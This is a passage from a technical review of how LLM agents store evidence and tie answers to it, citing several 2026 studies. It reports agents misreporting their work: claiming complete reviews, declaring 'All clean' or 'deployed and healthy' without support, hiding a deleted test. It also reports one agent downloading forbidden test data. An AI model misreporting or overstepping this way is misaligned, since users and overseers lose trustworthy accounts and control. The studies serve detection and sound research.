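| Always the log | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

On LoCoMo, the tiered design recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that summaries had lost. The paper reports a 54.1% saving in input tokens, but the saving is about 46% when the tokens the router reads are included. On LongMemEval, the design recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy and saved about a third of the tokens. The version that always reads the log still searches for relevant pages, so the comparison is between selecting information before the question is asked and selecting it afterwards, not between filtering and no filtering.

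The summaries failed mostly because they lost information. Zhu and colleagues attributed 41% of 378 wrong answers on LoCoMo to missing facts and another 29% to summaries that were too general, such as one that turned "Sweden" into "her home country". They attributed only 11% mainly to faulty reasoning.

The router catches many of these cases but also misses many. On those 378 questions, it opened the log 272 times and relied on the summaries 106 times. The summaries contained what the answer needed in only 10 of those 106 cases. EvidenceLoop's solvers have the same weakness when they decide whether to retrieve a stored page.

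The links from summaries to pages also helped. On questions where the system opened the log, it answered 81.7% correctly with the links and 77.5% when it had to search the log without them. Over all questions, the difference was only 1.5 points.

After opening the log, TierMem can write what it found into a new summary, again with a link. Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions three times with this feature on. The number of questions the system answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245 out of 1,540, while overall accuracy stayed within a point. Repeating identical questions is the most favourable test for this feature, and real users would benefit only to the extent that their new questions resemble their old ones.

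### When the record of the work is evidence

Answers often include claims about the search itself, and failed calls are relevant to those claims, even though they are procedural noise for the facts about Kane Cornes's family. For example, the claim "no source mentions a half-brother" depends on which sources the agent opened, so a search that timed out matters. The same goes for any claim that the agent checked, tested or finished something.

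| Claim in the answer | Record that the claim depends on |
|---|---|
| No source mentions a half-brother | The searches that the agent ran, including those that failed |
| I reviewed every file | The list of assigned files and the list of files it opened |
| The code checker found no problems | The checker's full output |
| The fix is live and working | The version of the software that the test examined |

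An evidence memory that contains only positive findings can't support claims like these. If an agent saved a fact from each of six files out of ten, a writer who sees only those six records can't tell whether the other four files were irrelevant, unreadable or never opened.

EChO-Agent retries a failed tool up to twice and, if it still fails, records the result as unavailable so that the model doesn't invent one. Without this label, the model could misread a missing emotion report as evidence that the clip has no emotion in it. The label works only when the failure is detected, and some tools return partial data without any error.

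Agents often give a misleading picture of how much they checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, in which an agent reviews a set of files and reports any problems. The five tasks include a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the researchers prompted the agent to explain how it scoped the review. They ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks.

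To measure coverage, software searches the trace for lines that appear in only one of the files. If a single such line reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that it delegates work to), the file counts as touched. This is a lenient standard, but in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs the agent left at least one assigned file untouched. A judge model then compared the final report with the coverage data and sorted the 774 incomplete runs:

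- In 53%, the agent claimed a complete review.
- In 28%, it didn't mention the gap.
- In 20%, it admitted that the review was incomplete.

So about four in five incomplete reviews misled the reader about coverage. Each task contained between one and four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew there was more to check.

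The agent reported a defect 83% of the time when it had received every line needed to identify it, and 2% of the time otherwise. Touching every file is a weak guarantee that the agent has read enough of the text, since in about 18% of the runs where it did so, it had read less than half.

Smyth and colleagues also compared runs that required subagents with runs that prohibited them. Subagents increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the runs that were still incomplete misled the reader, depending on the model. Subagents raised this share for the Claude models. One plausible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a subagent returns a summary of what it found, so the main agent may never see what the subagent skipped.

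These percentages don't apply to all agent work. The researchers adjusted the tasks, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Five tasks is also a small sample. But the benchmark does show that having a record of its tool calls isn't enough to make an agent report its coverage accurately. Agents working without subagents had their own tool calls in context, and many still described their coverage wrongly. Software worked out which files each run had missed without asking a model, so a system could compute the same list and store it with the findings.

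Real software projects have similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work behind them. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. Most of these claims would count here as unsupported claims about the agent's own work.

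In one case of bad filtering, an agent ran a code checker called Biome but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line reported that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then told the user "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same line when it has found problems, and the filter had discarded the part of the output that would have contained the result.

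In another case, an agent deployed a fix and described the live system as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. The record would need to include the version number to expose the error, because "health check passed" alone would support the false report.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing real work and passing real tests. In one case, a plugin started successfully in a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the simulated test passed and that the real start-up "remains to be checked". They recommend that agents store established results with their evidence and keep a separate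 list of pending checks. They haven't tested whether this changes what people do with the reports.

How common the problem appears depends on what one counts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, some of which came from the public dataset that Yang and colleagues used. The 37% figure covers reports with any unfaithful claim, including minor ones such as a wrong tally of to-do items. Neither figure describes coding agents in general, because the public dataset comes from developers who chose to share their logs.

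One of Zhang's severe cases also involved an omission. An agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and told the user that the tests had been converted. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its report. An extraction step that searched this trace only for accomplishments would also leave out the deletion.

### Separate stores for findings and procedure

One response is to store findings separately from procedure, so that the writer can work from a short record while the system keeps the long one. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for scientists that has two memories. An empirical memory holds what the research has found, and a procedural memory describes the code the system has written. The agent that directs the research reads the empirical memory. The agent that runs analyses starts each task with a fresh context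 and uses the procedural memory to find code it can reuse.

DiscoveryAgent tests one hypothesis per round. At the end of each round, three model-based agents update the empirical memory. The integrator merges the new report into the old memory and tries to keep every detail. The analyzer marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk that shortening them would lose technical information. The refiner then makes only the low-risk cuts. This is much more cautious than a single instruction to summarise, but a model still judges which details matter.

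The empirical memory also keeps negative results. In a study of genes and autoimmune disease, an early round tested whether likely disease genes influence more genes than their neighbours on the chromosome do. They didn't, and this result helped redirect later rounds. A filter that kept only confirmed hypotheses would have discarded it, and the system might have tried the same idea again.

DiscoveryAgent keeps a complete record behind both memories. It saves a checkpoint after every query and keeps past versions of its code and data. Scientists can ask questions about this record through an audit agent, a separate model that searches it. During one project, an audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to predict, despite an instruction not to. A list of findings would have shown only a good score, not the download. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint,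 blocked access to the data and repeated the later work.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the record helps an auditor detect altered claims. They took 50 claims from the system's reports on a star-classification task and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the complete record, compared with 0.268 when it had only the altered report.

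The test especially favours the record, because the researchers created each error by making the report disagree with it. An error in the original analysis would appear in both, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. How the record was organised also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of two other research agents, where a correct figure was sometimes buried in a program's output and the summary only pointed to another file.

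None of this isolates the benefit of having two memories. Queen and colleagues didn't run a full set of ablations because of the expense, and the auditors had the complete checkpoints. The procedural memory helps the next agent reuse code, which is a narrower purpose than its name may suggest. Neither memory is designed to list what the system never checked, so a scientist who wants that list has to ask an audit agent to look through the checkpoints.

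## How is the final answer tied to the stored evidence?

In the standard agent loop, the model draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the question and the whole trace:

y ~ p_θ(· | q, T)

Evidence-conditioned generation replaces the trace with a selected set of evidence:

y ~ p_θ(· | q, E), where E comes from T

Here q is the question, y is the answer, T is the trace, E is the selected evidence and θ stands for the model's parameters.

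θ appears in both lines, so the model can still fill a gap in E with something it learned in training. If E lacked the record that names Nicole's husband, for example, a model that remembers the Cornes family could still answer "Graham Cornes". Nothing in the formula rules that out, so designers add further limits on the writer, the model call that produces the final answer.

### Limiting what the writer sees

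The least restrictive way to limit the final answer to the stored evidence is to put only the selected evidence in the writer's prompt. *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that moves through simulated rooms and handles objects. The tool outputs are camera views and reports on whether an action succeeded. In one type of question, the agent must determine whether a small object, such as a cherry, is inside a glass flask or merely behind it.

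EviSeek's agent starts by listing what it would need to see, without assuming an answer. For the cherry, that might be a view into the flask from above. The agent then plans and carries out a few subtasks to get those views, deciding along the way which to keep. It puts each one it keeps on an "evidence board", together with the action that produced it and the need it serves. The writer gets the question, the list of needs and the board, but not the plan or the full history.

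Li and colleagues compared EviSeek with the benchmark's own agent on 3,436 questions, giving both agents the same model and a limit of 30 actions. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.7% with Qwen3-VL-32B, and from 55.7% to 59.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gains could come from better exploration as well as from the board.

A replay experiment with Qwen separates the two. The researchers kept EviSeek's recorded runs and repeated only the answering step, so the exploration was identical:

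- With the ordinary agent's memory, which holds the full text history and at most the six latest views, accuracy fell by 5.1 points.
- With views sampled evenly from the run, up to the board's limit of 20, accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

The board could have done better in the first comparison only because it keeps older views, which the ordinary memory drops. That doesn't explain its advantage over even sampling, because EviSeek's runs averaged about 18 actions, so 20 evenly sampled views would probably cover most of a typical run. The model still did better with the four or five images it normally received from the board. This is fairly good evidence that selection itself helped the writer, at least for this model and with images.

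Selection didn't help everywhere. On questions that compare sizes or distances, EviSeek did about eight points worse than the ordinary agent with both models.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 grade whether the images given to the writer contained the decisive evidence. With Qwen, correct answers weighted by this grade account for 38.7 of EviSeek's 52.7 points of accuracy. The other 14 points come from correct answers with missing or incomplete visual support, compared with 13.7 for the ordinary agent. The board therefore produced more supported correct answers without reducing the unsupported ones. Some of EviSeek's 14 points may come from answers based on text reports of what an action did, which the grader didn't see, and others may come from lucky guesses.

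EviSeek's prompt makes some guessing inevitable. It requires the writer to answer "strictly from what the board's frames actually show" but forbids the answer "not sure". The agent can finish its plan without keeping any views, and the writer must still choose an answer. This prompt suits the benchmark, which scores abstention as an error.

### Tying each claim to a record

A long report needs finer control because a writer with hundreds of records can easily cite the wrong one. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long et al., 2026) describes a research agent that chooses the evidence for each claim before it writes any prose.

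During the search, a reader model extracts findings from each web page. Every finding needs an exact quote of 200 to 500 characters, and the system discards findings without one. It stores the quote under an evidence ID, along with a summary, the source and the point that the finding addresses. Three kinds of model call then produce the report:

1. **The outline planner** reads summaries of all the findings and divides the report into sections. It drops a section if too few records back it up.
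2. **The section planner** sees the summaries and evidence IDs for one section, but no quotes. It writes a list of claims and binds each one to between two and five IDs.
3. **The section writer** gets those claims and the quotes for their IDs. Other records never enter its prompt.

After the writer finishes, a small program deletes any citation marker whose ID is not in the section's plan.

One run, on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, collected 594 records and produced 52 planned claims in eight sections. Its report includes the claim that Norway's sovereign wealth fund excludes companies that get more than 30% of their revenue from mining coal for power stations, with a citation to the fund's guidelines. But before the writing began, the agent had stopped looking for a coal threshold because the fund's exclusions were "qualitative, not quantitative". The agent may have overlooked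 the figure in a stored quote, or the writer may have produced it from its training data and attached a plausible citation. The link could lead to the right document in either case, so an auditor would have to read the stored quote to find out which happened.

Zhao and colleagues tested VeriTrace on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. A judge model compares each report with one written by an expert and scores it, with 50 meaning equal quality. When all the systems used Qwen3.5-27B, VeriTrace scored 52.6 and its closest rival, WebWeaver, scored 50.8. The score measures qualities such as insight and readability, but not whether the evidence supports the claims.

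VeriTrace did less well on the benchmark's separate measure of citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that their sources support. It scored 68% with the Qwen model and 73% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with WebWeaver's published 78%. WebWeaver used a different and larger Qwen model, so the gap doesn't show that binding claims to IDs made citations worse. But between a quarter and a third of VeriTrace's citations failed the check, so the binding didn't guarantee accurate citations.

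The experiments can't show how much binding claims to IDs helped, because every reduced version of VeriTrace kept the whole writing process. The researchers removed only parts that guide the search and organise the findings. With all of those parts removed, VeriTrace's score fell to 49.8, slightly below WebWeaver's, even though its claims were still bound to IDs. VeriTrace's lead in report quality therefore depended on its search and organisation.

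### Requiring enough evidence before writing

*Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the strictest rule. Its system, ADORE, writes reports for people who need to search a company's internal documents, including employees of the software company Atlassian. For each planned section, ADORE stores a set of admissible evidence and a list of the points that need support. It may use only the evidence stored for a section when writing that section, which the paper calls a "hard constraint" on generation.

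ADORE also uses the store to decide when to stop searching. After each round, it checks whether every section has enough support. For example, if a section on a product's risks has evidence about security but none about cost, the system searches for evidence about cost and revises that section. It stops when the evidence covers the plan, whereas EviSeek's agent can stop with an empty board.

ADORE scored 52.65 on DeepResearch Bench, just ahead of the next system in the paper's comparison, which scored 52.44. On DeepConsult, a set of business research questions, a judge model preferred ADORE's report to one from ChatGPT Deep Research 77% of the time and the ChatGPT report 4% of the time. Both comparisons are between complete products, with different models and search tools. You et al. didn't test ADORE without the constraint and left detailed measures of citation accuracy to future work. Judges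 liked the reports, but these results don't show that the reports contained fewer unsupported claims.

"Hard constraint" may also overstate what the system can enforce. The audit the paper describes checks that cited sources and quoted passages appear in the section's evidence, so a claim that misreads a real source would pass. ADORE compresses long sources into summaries before writing, so a mistake in a summary could become admissible evidence.

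### What the limits don't prevent

A filter like VeriTrace's might have to check an answer to the Cornes question that includes a fact from the writer's training. For example, the writer might add that Graham Cornes was the first coach of the Adelaide football club. This is true, but no stored record supports it, because the stored evidence covers only the family relationships.

| How the writer cites the coaching claim | What the filter does | What the reader gets |
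|---|---|---|
| With an ID outside the plan | Deletes the marker | An unsupported sentence with no citation |
| With the ID of the article on Nicole | Keeps the marker | A misattribution that looks like a sourced fact |
| With no marker | Nothing | An unsupported sentence with no citation |

In all three cases the sentence survives, because the filter looks only at citation markers.

Similarly, in VeriTrace's run on government investment, the section planner linked record 64 to a claim about Norway pausing its exclusion decisions, but record 64 wasn't part of that section's evidence. The software removed the reference and then passed the claim to the writer.

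The filter also works on whole sections. If a section's plan contains 20 IDs, the writer can attach any of them to any sentence in that section, including an ID that the planner chose for a different claim. To keep the report coherent, the writer also sees up to 15,000 characters of the preceding sections with their citation markers removed, so it can repeat a fact from those sections without having the evidence behind it.

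Software can reliably keep a record out of a prompt, and a writer can't quote a passage it never received unless it memorised it in training. Software can also reliably delete a marker, but an instruction to use only the evidence relies on the model to comply. A system could also delete every sentence without a citation, but a writer could satisfy that rule by citing something irrelevant. To catch irrelevant citations, the system has to check whether each finished claim follows from its source.

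### Taking the last decision away from the model

When a question has a short answer, a system can restrict the output itself. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, proposed this in June for stored facts that contradict each other. They split answering into two steps:

K = extract(q, R)

y = rule(K)

A language model first lists every fact in the retrieved text that matches the question, without choosing between them. The list contains each candidate answer and its version number. A fixed rule then picks the newest candidate. Ordinary code can apply this rule, which ensures that the answer comes from the list. If the list is empty, the code returns "no answer". The model's learned knowledge can still influence the list, but not the selection from it.

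Reddy and Challaram tested the split on a benchmark of numbered facts in which later, deliberately false facts replace earlier ones. For example, fact 12 might place a company's headquarters in its real city, and fact 900 might place it somewhere else. The instructions state that higher numbers are newer, so only the false city counts as correct. A model that answers from its parameters will usually fail, which makes the benchmark a good test of whether an answer comes from the evidence.

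The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten retrieved facts in each version of the experiment. The columns show the total size, in tokens, of the memory the facts came from, with 100 questions at each size.

| How the system answers | 6,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model extracts, then model applies the rule | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
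| Model extracts, then code applies the rule | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement came from extracting the candidates first. Moving the rule into code added only two points, so the model could usually pick the highest number from the extracted list. Code helped more on the 205 questions with at least two candidates, where it was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%.

The gain from extraction is less certain than the table suggests, because the direct version used a different prompt, a different output format, and a setting that makes outputs more random. Extraction also created some errors. The direct version was right and the coded version was wrong on 10.5% of all questions, partly because the extractor sometimes rejected valid facts.

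The method did not help on a second benchmark, which uses dated conversations instead of numbered facts. The split system got 26 of 45 questions right and the direct one got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Reddy and Challaram limit their claim to questions about a current value where each fact has an explicit version number or date. Code can answer such questions by choosing the highest version number, but most questions that a deep research agent faces, such as which of two conflicting explanations for a recession is better, can't be settled by a rule like that.

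### Having the evidence and using it

GPT-4o-mini saw only ten facts at a time in that experiment, yet it still got about a third of the questions wrong when it had to do everything in one step. Retrieval may have caused some of these errors, but not all of them, since the same ten facts also produced better results. WebDetective's Forget category also includes failures to combine clean evidence. Apparently, a model can fail to use evidence even when the selection is short and relevant.

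*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple version of this failure. In one task, the prompt states that KEY1 is "apple" and then that KEY2 is "banana", with filler text after each statement, and finally asks for KEY1. Small models often answer with the wrong word from the prompt, frequently the most recent one.

To find out whether such a model had lost the right word or merely failed to output it, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct word from the model's internal state. They tested it on cases where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen the wrong word. The probe recovered the right word 74% of the time with filler stretches of 256 tokens and 39% of the time with 512, compared with about 2% by chance in the 256-token case.

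The data-processing inequality, which limits what a filter can preserve, also applies inside a model. If V is the correct word, H is the model's final internal state and Y is its choice of word, then I(V; Y) can't exceed I(V; H). Karim and colleagues call the ratio of the two the "routing efficiency":

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

A ratio near one means the choice reflects nearly everything the internal state contains about the correct word, while a ratio near zero means the information is there but barely affects the choice. More retrieval won't fix a low ratio by itself, because the model already has the information it needs.

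Repeating the right fact close to the question can help a lot. With filler stretches of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the correct pair every 128 tokens. Evidence-conditioned generation similarly places a few selected facts next to the question, but a real system has to work out which facts are correct, which the researchers already knew. A model that favours recent text would probably also be easy to mislead with a wrong record in the same position. The researchers designed a control with wrong restatements but reported results only for correct ones.

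Most of these tests used models with two or three billion parameters, which are far smaller and weaker than today's leading models. Performance varied widely even among these small models, with Gemma-2-2B getting 99.5% right on the KEY1 task with 256-token filler and Qwen2.5-3B getting 11%. The experiments show that a model can contain an answer without outputting it, but not how often this happens in current agents.

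In November, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied a more realistic setting in *Delivered, Not Used*. They ran a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 500 software problems from real projects, with four configurations of three memory systems. The systems supplied lessons from past bug fixes, notes from the agent's earlier tasks, or general procedures. Across 8,000 runs, a judge model examined what each memory entry added to the agent's existing context and whether it affected the agent's later actions. Software checked that the judge had read the parts of the record it relied on.

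The agent solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the problems with memory and 73.0% without it. The judge's assessments help explain why the memories made so little difference:

- Between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system.
- Of the relevant entries, the agent left between 51.3% and 79.7% unused. It didn't act on them, mention them or open a fuller version.
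- Of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, 421 helped and 16 did harm. Another 64 made no difference, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

The agent may have had good reason to leave some entries unused, since it could solve most of the problems without help and some entries repeated what it could already see. But about half of the unused relevant entries in two of the systems, and 90% in the third, contained new information.

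Most of these effects were not visible in the success rates. Among runs where a memory helped, 23% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs with a harmful memory succeeded. Judging runs only by outcome would have meant crediting the memory in some runs where it did harm.

The percentages probably don't carry over to an evidence memory for written answers. Most of the entries that Xu and colleagues studied came from other tasks, so they were much more likely to be irrelevant than pages an agent had just found for the current question. It is also harder to tell whether an agent used an entry in writing than in code. A citation shows that the writer attached a record to a sentence, but the writer may have already known the answer and picked a record that agreed with it. A more direct test is to change the stored fact and see whether the answer changes too. Reddy and Challaram's experiment does roughly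 this with its false replacements.

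## How are claims checked against the evidence before release?

VeriTrace's filter can confirm that a citation points to a planned record, but not that the record supports the sentence. A stricter check for support usually passes fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones, so what the system does with rejected claims matters a lot.

### Exact quotations

The simplest check is to look for the exact words. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, built one into a system that writes medical notes from recorded appointments. A speech-recognition program transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, with quotations as evidence for safety-relevant fields such as allergies. A second call to the same model, the guard, removes anything that the transcript doesn't support. Ordinary code then applies two rules:

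- Discard any quotation that isn't an exact substring of the transcript, meaning an unbroken run of its characters.
- Blank any high-stakes field that has no quotation left.

If the model invents a penicillin allergy and a quotation to support it, the code will catch the invented quotation. It will also discard a genuine quotation if the model changed one word, and may then blank a field that was correct. Jiang and colleagues accept less complete notes in exchange for traceable ones. A doctor reading the notes needs to know that a blank allergy field means the system found no usable evidence, not that the patient has no allergies.

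The code doesn't check relevance, so a genuine remark about a sore ankle would pass as evidence of an allergy unless the guard rejected it. It also can't detect mistakes in the transcript, because a quotation that repeats a mistake still matches the text. In one of the paper's examples, a patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless is recorded as managing three or four steps. In another, pain that has lasted two hours is recorded as lasting two days.

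The researchers tested the system on 272 simulated appointments with added noise, and a judge model compared each note with a reference that doctors had checked. At the loudest noise level, the guard and the code together cut the share of unsafe notes from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech, and from 40.4% to 33.5% with ambient noise such as traffic. A note could count as unsafe for leaving out a documented warning sign, so these figures already include some of the harm from blanking fields. The original system was told to quote its evidence word for word, which suggests the instruction alone wasn't enough. But the researchers didn't test the guard and the code separately, so it's unclear how much the exact matching contributed.

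### The right number in the wrong place

Numbers are easy to search for, but the same number can appear in many places and mean different things. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) examined papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments. Annotators traced 158 of 211 reported results to the correct place in the agents' result files. Another 47 were misattributed, and 6 had no source in the files. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its method, but the figure was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which matched only a log line about a step that took 1.57 seconds.

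The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the number. On papers held out for the final test, this check rejected only 13% of the unsupported numbers (its specificity). Even among numbers that the researchers had deliberately altered, 88% matched something in the files.

Their own checker also compares the words around the number with the label on each matching entry. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the context score is

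s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The top line counts the words they share. The bottom line lowers the score of long labels, which would otherwise share a few words with almost anything. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" contained 0.87487. This pair scored 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring entry, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

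The checker then runs a decoy test. It scores up to ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certifies the actual number only if it outscores all of them. The table shows each step's effect on the 211 results. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that annotators could trace, and recall is the share of traceable numbers that the checker accepted.

| Rule | Accepted | Traceable | Precision | Recall |
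|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% |
| Surrounding words match too | 103 | 95 | 92% | 60% |
| Number also beats the decoys | 85 | 78 | 92% | 49% |

The context score removed most of the misattributions, but the checker then accepted only half as many numbers. The decoy test reduced recall further without improving precision. It is meant to catch wrong numbers that happen to appear near a plausible label, and these were rare in the sample. The test cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%.

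Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the full checker certifies only 23% of claims, after adjusting for a sample that contained more certified numbers than a typical paper would. Most of the uncertified claims are probably supported. Deleting every uncertified number in the sample would remove 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but also 80 of the 158 supported ones. The researchers recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person instead.

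### A model as the judge

Matching words doesn't work well for paraphrases or inferences, so many designs, including EvidenceLoop, ask a language model whether the evidence supports the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and best-matching entries that the annotators saw. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the word-matching checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, while the checker accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. The two methods worked best together. Of 129 results not used for tuning, 52 passed both checks, and annotators could trace 51.

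A judge can also reject claims too readily. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions without looking anything up. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, then split each answer into atomic claims and compared the general medical claims with passages from European treatment guidelines. It labelled each of these claims supported, refuted or unverifiable.

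The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of retrieving passages and reviewed all 606 refuted claims by hand. That total counts a claim again each time it came up in another run. They also asked GPT-5.4 for a second opinion based on the same passages.

| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Refuted by the verifier | Refuted by both models |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination, which contradicted the guideline | 284 | 234 |
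| Consistent with the guideline (verifier error) | 235 | 113 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 21 |
| From a different version of the guideline | 37 | 15 |
| **Total** | **606** | **383** |

If a system deleted every claim that the verifier refuted, about 47 of every 100 deletions would remove a real error, and 39 would remove a claim that agreed with the guideline. Another 8 would remove claims that are correct according to some other source, though a system meant to report only what its evidence supports should arguably delete those anyway. The last 6 would remove claims from a different version of the guideline, which a doctor looking for current advice would probably not miss.

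Wrongly deleting a claim can also damage the rest of the answer. If an answer recommends a drug and then says that patients with kidney disease shouldn't take it, deleting the warning makes the recommendation dangerous for those patients.

The verifier wrongly refuted less than 2% of the correct claims it checked, but correct claims so outnumbered wrong ones that it produced nearly as many false alarms as real catches. It accepted 14,274 claims, and a doctor reviewed 100 of them without seeing the verdicts. From that review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. The verifier therefore checked roughly 14,000 correct claims, of which it wrongly refuted 235, and only about 740 wrong ones.

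By the same estimate, the verifier caught fewer than 40% of the wrong claims. This figure is very uncertain because the doctor found only five errors in the sample. The paper's 95% interval for the error rate implies that the verifier caught between 23% and 75% of the wrong claims.

Deleting a claim only when both models refute it would cut wrongful deletions from 235 to 113, but would leave 50 more hallucinations in the answers. Even then, only 61% of the deleted claims would be hallucinations. GPT-5.4 also wrote the original answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them.

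The counts in the table depend on human judgement too. A doctor confirmed the hallucination labels, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the verifier-error labels. GPT-4.1-mini is also much weaker than current models, so its error rate may be a poor guide to a newer verifier's.

The system in the study rewrote refuted claims instead of deleting them, up to three times per answer. Rewriting corrected 38 of 59 distinct hallucinations. However, the verifier also wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims, and the model's rewrites turned 15 of these from correct statements into errors.

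The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error. This figure counts only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, so it omits errors in claims it had accepted. At an error rate of 3.2%, the accepted claims alone would contain about one error for every four answers.

The system also leaves unverifiable claims in the answer. This makes sense if the aim is to remove contradictions, but an evidence memory is meant to meet a stricter standard, that every claim is supported. Under that standard, a claim that the passages neither support nor contradict would have to count as a failure.

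### Provenance for each sentence

A judge's task is easier if the writer states exactly what each sentence relies on. In *TRACER* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues trained a model to do this for questions about images. The model can use seven tools, including a text reader, a web search and a calculator. Along with each sentence of its answer, it writes at least one record that names a tool call, copies the relevant part of the output and gives one of three relations:

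- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats what the tool returned.
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens it.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from one or more outputs, perhaps by calculation.

The label indicates what kind of check the sentence needs. Code can test whether a quotation matches its source, but a person or a model has to judge whether a compression left out something important or an inference is sound. In the paper's dataset, about two-thirds of the records are quotations and 23% are inferences.

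The checks test whether each record is correctly formatted, whether the tool call happened, whether the copied text appears in the call's output, and whether the stated relation holds. In the last stage of training, a single failed record sets the reward for the whole answer to zero. Yu and colleagues use the checks to train and score the model, but a system could also run them before releasing an answer.

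The starting model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which is fairly small. After training on tool use alone, it answered 70.9% of the test questions correctly. Training with provenance records raised this to 73.6%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised it to 78.2%. The 2.6-point gain from the first step is a fairer measure of what the records added than the full gain, because the model trained on tool use alone didn't get the reinforcement learning stage. A judge model rated every record from the final version sound in 93.6% of the test cases, so even a model trained for provenance made some provenance errors.

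### Removing the evidence

While building their dataset, Yu and colleagues also tested whether each answer depended on the evidence it cited. They removed one cited piece of evidence, kept the rest of the run, and had a verifier reassess the answer and its records. If nothing changed, they discarded the record.

An unchanged answer can mean several things. In the Cornes trace, for example:

- **The evidence had a duplicate.** Without the article on Kane, the mirror site's copy still names Chad as the brother.
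- **The model already knew the fact.** Without the article on Nicole, the model might still answer from memory.
- **The citation was wrong.** If the writer had cited Nicole's article for Graham's coaching career, removing the article would change nothing, because the claim never came from it.

The test treats all of these cases alike, although only the wrong citation is a fault. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and call the test a conservative filter. For a dataset, the main drawback of such a filter is that it discards some good examples. But the same test would be a poor reason to delete a claim before release, because the claims most likely to survive the loss of a source include those that several sources confirm.

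A changed answer doesn't prove that the evidence supports the claim either. If a claim came from misreading a source, removing the source would probably remove the claim too, even though the source never supported it.

### Requiring a proof

The most demanding check asks for a formal proof. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables and checks its reasoning with Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs. For the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", it works like this:

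1. The system turns the question into a formal statement with a blank in it: crater ___ has the largest diameter.
2. A language model requests the largest value in the diameter column. Ordinary code finds the value, 78, along with the name in the same row, Cleopatra, and records the call.
3. A rule written for this table, which Ren calls a lift, states that the "name" column identifies the craters. With this rule, a fact about a row becomes a fact about a crater.
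4. The model fills in the blank with "Cleopatra" and writes a proof that uses the tool's result and the lift.
5. Lean checks the proof. If it passes, the system marks the answer as verified. If it fails, the model can try again until it runs out of steps, and then the system abstains.

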